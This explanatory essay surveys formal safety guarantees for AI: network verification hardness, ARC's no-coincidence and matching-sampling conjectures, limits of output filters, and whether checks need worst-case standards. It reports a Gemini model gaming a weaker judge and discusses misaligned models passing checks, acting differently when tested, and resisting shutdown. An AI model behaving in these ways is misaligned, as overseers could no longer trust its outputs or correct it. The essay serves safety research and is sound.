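A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs can receive about 10³⁰ different combinations, so nobody can try them all. Reading the parameters doesn't provide a general shortcut, because deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that even for networks only three neurons wide, it is coNP-complete to decide whether the output stays above a given level for every input in a certain large set. Roughly, this means a single bad input proves that the answer is no, but there may be no short proof that the answer is yes.

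Researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the hardest problems of this kind take exponential time. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models proved it false in October. That alone doesn't make the checks practical, because a method that took 2 to the power √n steps would be faster than exponential time but would still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 inputs.

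These results are about the hardest networks. If a real network never misbehaves on any of 10³⁰ inputs, there may be a reason, and it may be short enough to check. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed as a general principle that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Paul Christiano and others at the Alignment Research Center tried to turn this into a precise claim, which the center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states for *reversible circuits*, networks of simple logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output.

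The circuit takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024. We would expect about 1,024 of these inputs to produce such an output, and the chance that none do is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns final zeros into ones.

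The *no-coincidence conjecture* says that there is an efficient checking program that reads a circuit together with a proposed explanation, such that

- for every circuit with the property, the program accepts some explanation of reasonable length (polynomial in the size of the circuit);
- for 99% of random circuits, it accepts no explanation at all.

The program may therefore wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property. If the conjecture ruled out such errors, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that short proofs exist for every "yes" answer to problems like the network check above.

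For AI, the forbidden output represents a catastrophe, and the explanation is a reason why the model never causes one. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out how to ask the question about neural networks. The question makes sense only if a random network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They showed that for very wide networks this depends on the activation function, which each neuron uses to turn its input into an output. The function must be nonlinear, and its output must average zero when its inputs are drawn from a bell curve. ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average above zero, but subtracting about 0.4 from its output corrects this.

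Dunbar and Aaronson write that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable traces inside a network. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect some inside AI models. Aaronson doubts the conjecture because he suspects that a network with such a property usually has it for a reason nobody could understand. ARC believes the conjecture, but thinks that if it is true, the usual axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The question is still open. Even a proof would show only that explanations exist, not that anyone can find them, and trained networks aren't random.

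ARC now works mainly on a more modest goal, estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe. Ordinary testing is bad at this. If a model does something terrible once in a billion uses, a million random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *matching sampling principle*, which is roughly that some "mechanistic" method, working from the structure of a computation instead of sample runs, can estimate the computation's average output at least as well as random sampling. With such a method, developers could train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe was low enough, even if they had never seen one.

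But "mechanistic" has no exact definition. ARC hoped to avoid needing one by using a purely mathematical test. The squared error of random sampling shrinks like 1/t after t samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always does slightly better, so that its squared errors add up to a finite total. It could then have searched for methods that pass this test. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 4, 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts queries to a black box, and makes the main version very likely false. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle or the no-coincidence conjecture. Hilton and colleagues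 say it barely reduces their confidence in the matching sampling principle, but makes them less hopeful of finding a simple formal substitute for it.

Developers could also use a separate program to screen a model's inputs and outputs without looking inside the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a filter weaker than the model it guards can't always separate harmful uses from harmless ones. A filter as strong as the model would need aligning too. Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. Their theorem rules out a guarantee for every model, but its proof uses specially constructed models, so filters may still be useful on real ones.

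### Is the worst case the right standard?

All this assumes that a guarantee should cover the worst case. *Extreme Security*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who work on alignment assume this too readily. The essay points out that "password" is a bad password only because attackers are likely to try it. In practice, security often depends on who the attacker is. High-frequency traders sometimes leave an exploitable bug in place to save a millisecond.

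When someone proposes a method for overseeing an AI, critics often describe a mind that could defeat that method. The essay argues that this treats the AI as if an adversary had designed it to pass our checks. A real AI comes from a particular training process, and anyone who claims that the process will produce such a mind should give evidence. The essay acknowledges that this kind of argument is fragile because it depends on guesses about how advanced AI will be built.

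One reader replied that misaligned models can pass the checks without an adversary, because training works by generating candidates and filtering them. Suppose training could produce any of a billion models, of which ten are aligned, and each of the others has a one in a million chance of passing every check. About 1,000 misaligned models would pass along with the ten aligned ones, so a developer who picked a passing model at random would get a misaligned one 99% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If aligned models were common, the same checks would work well.

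The Gemini model that learned to get wrong solutions past a weaker judge gives some evidence for the reply. Training rewarded any solution the judge accepted, so the judge's mistakes mattered as much as if an enemy had been looking for them, even though nobody had designed the model to deceive. A worst-case standard therefore makes sense for any check that developers train a model against, and for systems that outsiders will attack. It is less clearly right for a check that plays no part in training or in choosing between models, where evidence about what training usually produces should count for more.

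Cryptographers don't defend against every conceivable adversary either. They limit Eve's time and access, and they gave up on Dalenius's standard for statistics because no useful release could meet it. The essay is right that people should argue about which adversaries to include. But once they have chosen, a claim about all of those adversaries is useful because a single counterexample can refute it. ARC abandoned its conjecture because of a counterexample, after about a person-year of work.

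### Sorting the properties

A guarantee modelled on leakage definitions compares an AI's behaviour with and without a change to one input, so it doesn't require a definition of ideal behaviour. Other guarantees compare the AI with a trusted person or model, and some properties fit neither pattern.

| Property | What it requires | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one user's data from another | The same output to others if that user's data changes | Leakage-style |
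| Takes no orders from untrusted text | The same plan if the text changes | Leakage-style |
| Acts the same in tests and in real use | The same behaviour if signs of a test appear | Leakage-style |
| Doesn't tell users what they hope to hear | The same facts if the user's opinion changes | Leakage-style |
| Rarely causes harms that nobody listed | Not much more harm than a trusted person or model would cause | Relative to a baseline |
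| Doesn't talk people out of switching it off | No more influence than a trusted adviser would have | Relative to a baseline |
| Stops when told to | No action after the command | Neither, but an ordinary safety property |
| Is helpful in open-ended tasks | A judgement about which results are good | Neither |
| Acts well in situations nobody foresaw | The same judgement, about cases nobody has described | Neither |

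Leakage-style properties don't make an AI good, but they can make other evidence more trustworthy. Suppose that for every kind of harmful action,

Pr[action in real use] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[action in a matching test].

With ε = 0.1, a model that does harm once in 1,000 real uses must, on average, do harm at least 0.9 times in 1,000 tests. About 5,000 tests would have a 99% chance of revealing the problem. A model that is equally harmful in both settings satisfies the inequality too, so developers still need the tests. Proving the inequality for a real model would be hard, because the model may respond to differences between tests and real use that its developers haven't noticed.

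The baseline properties require people to agree on whom to trust. This may be manageable for the off switch, where the adviser only has to report relevant facts and answer questions. It is harder for an AI that runs a company or designs drugs, since no one's past record shows how safely they would act with the AI's abilities.

For the last two rows, people can often tell afterwards whether an AI helped, which is enough to compare models and train better ones. But the referee in a security game must have a rule for every result an adversary might cause, including results that people would still disagree about after seeing them.
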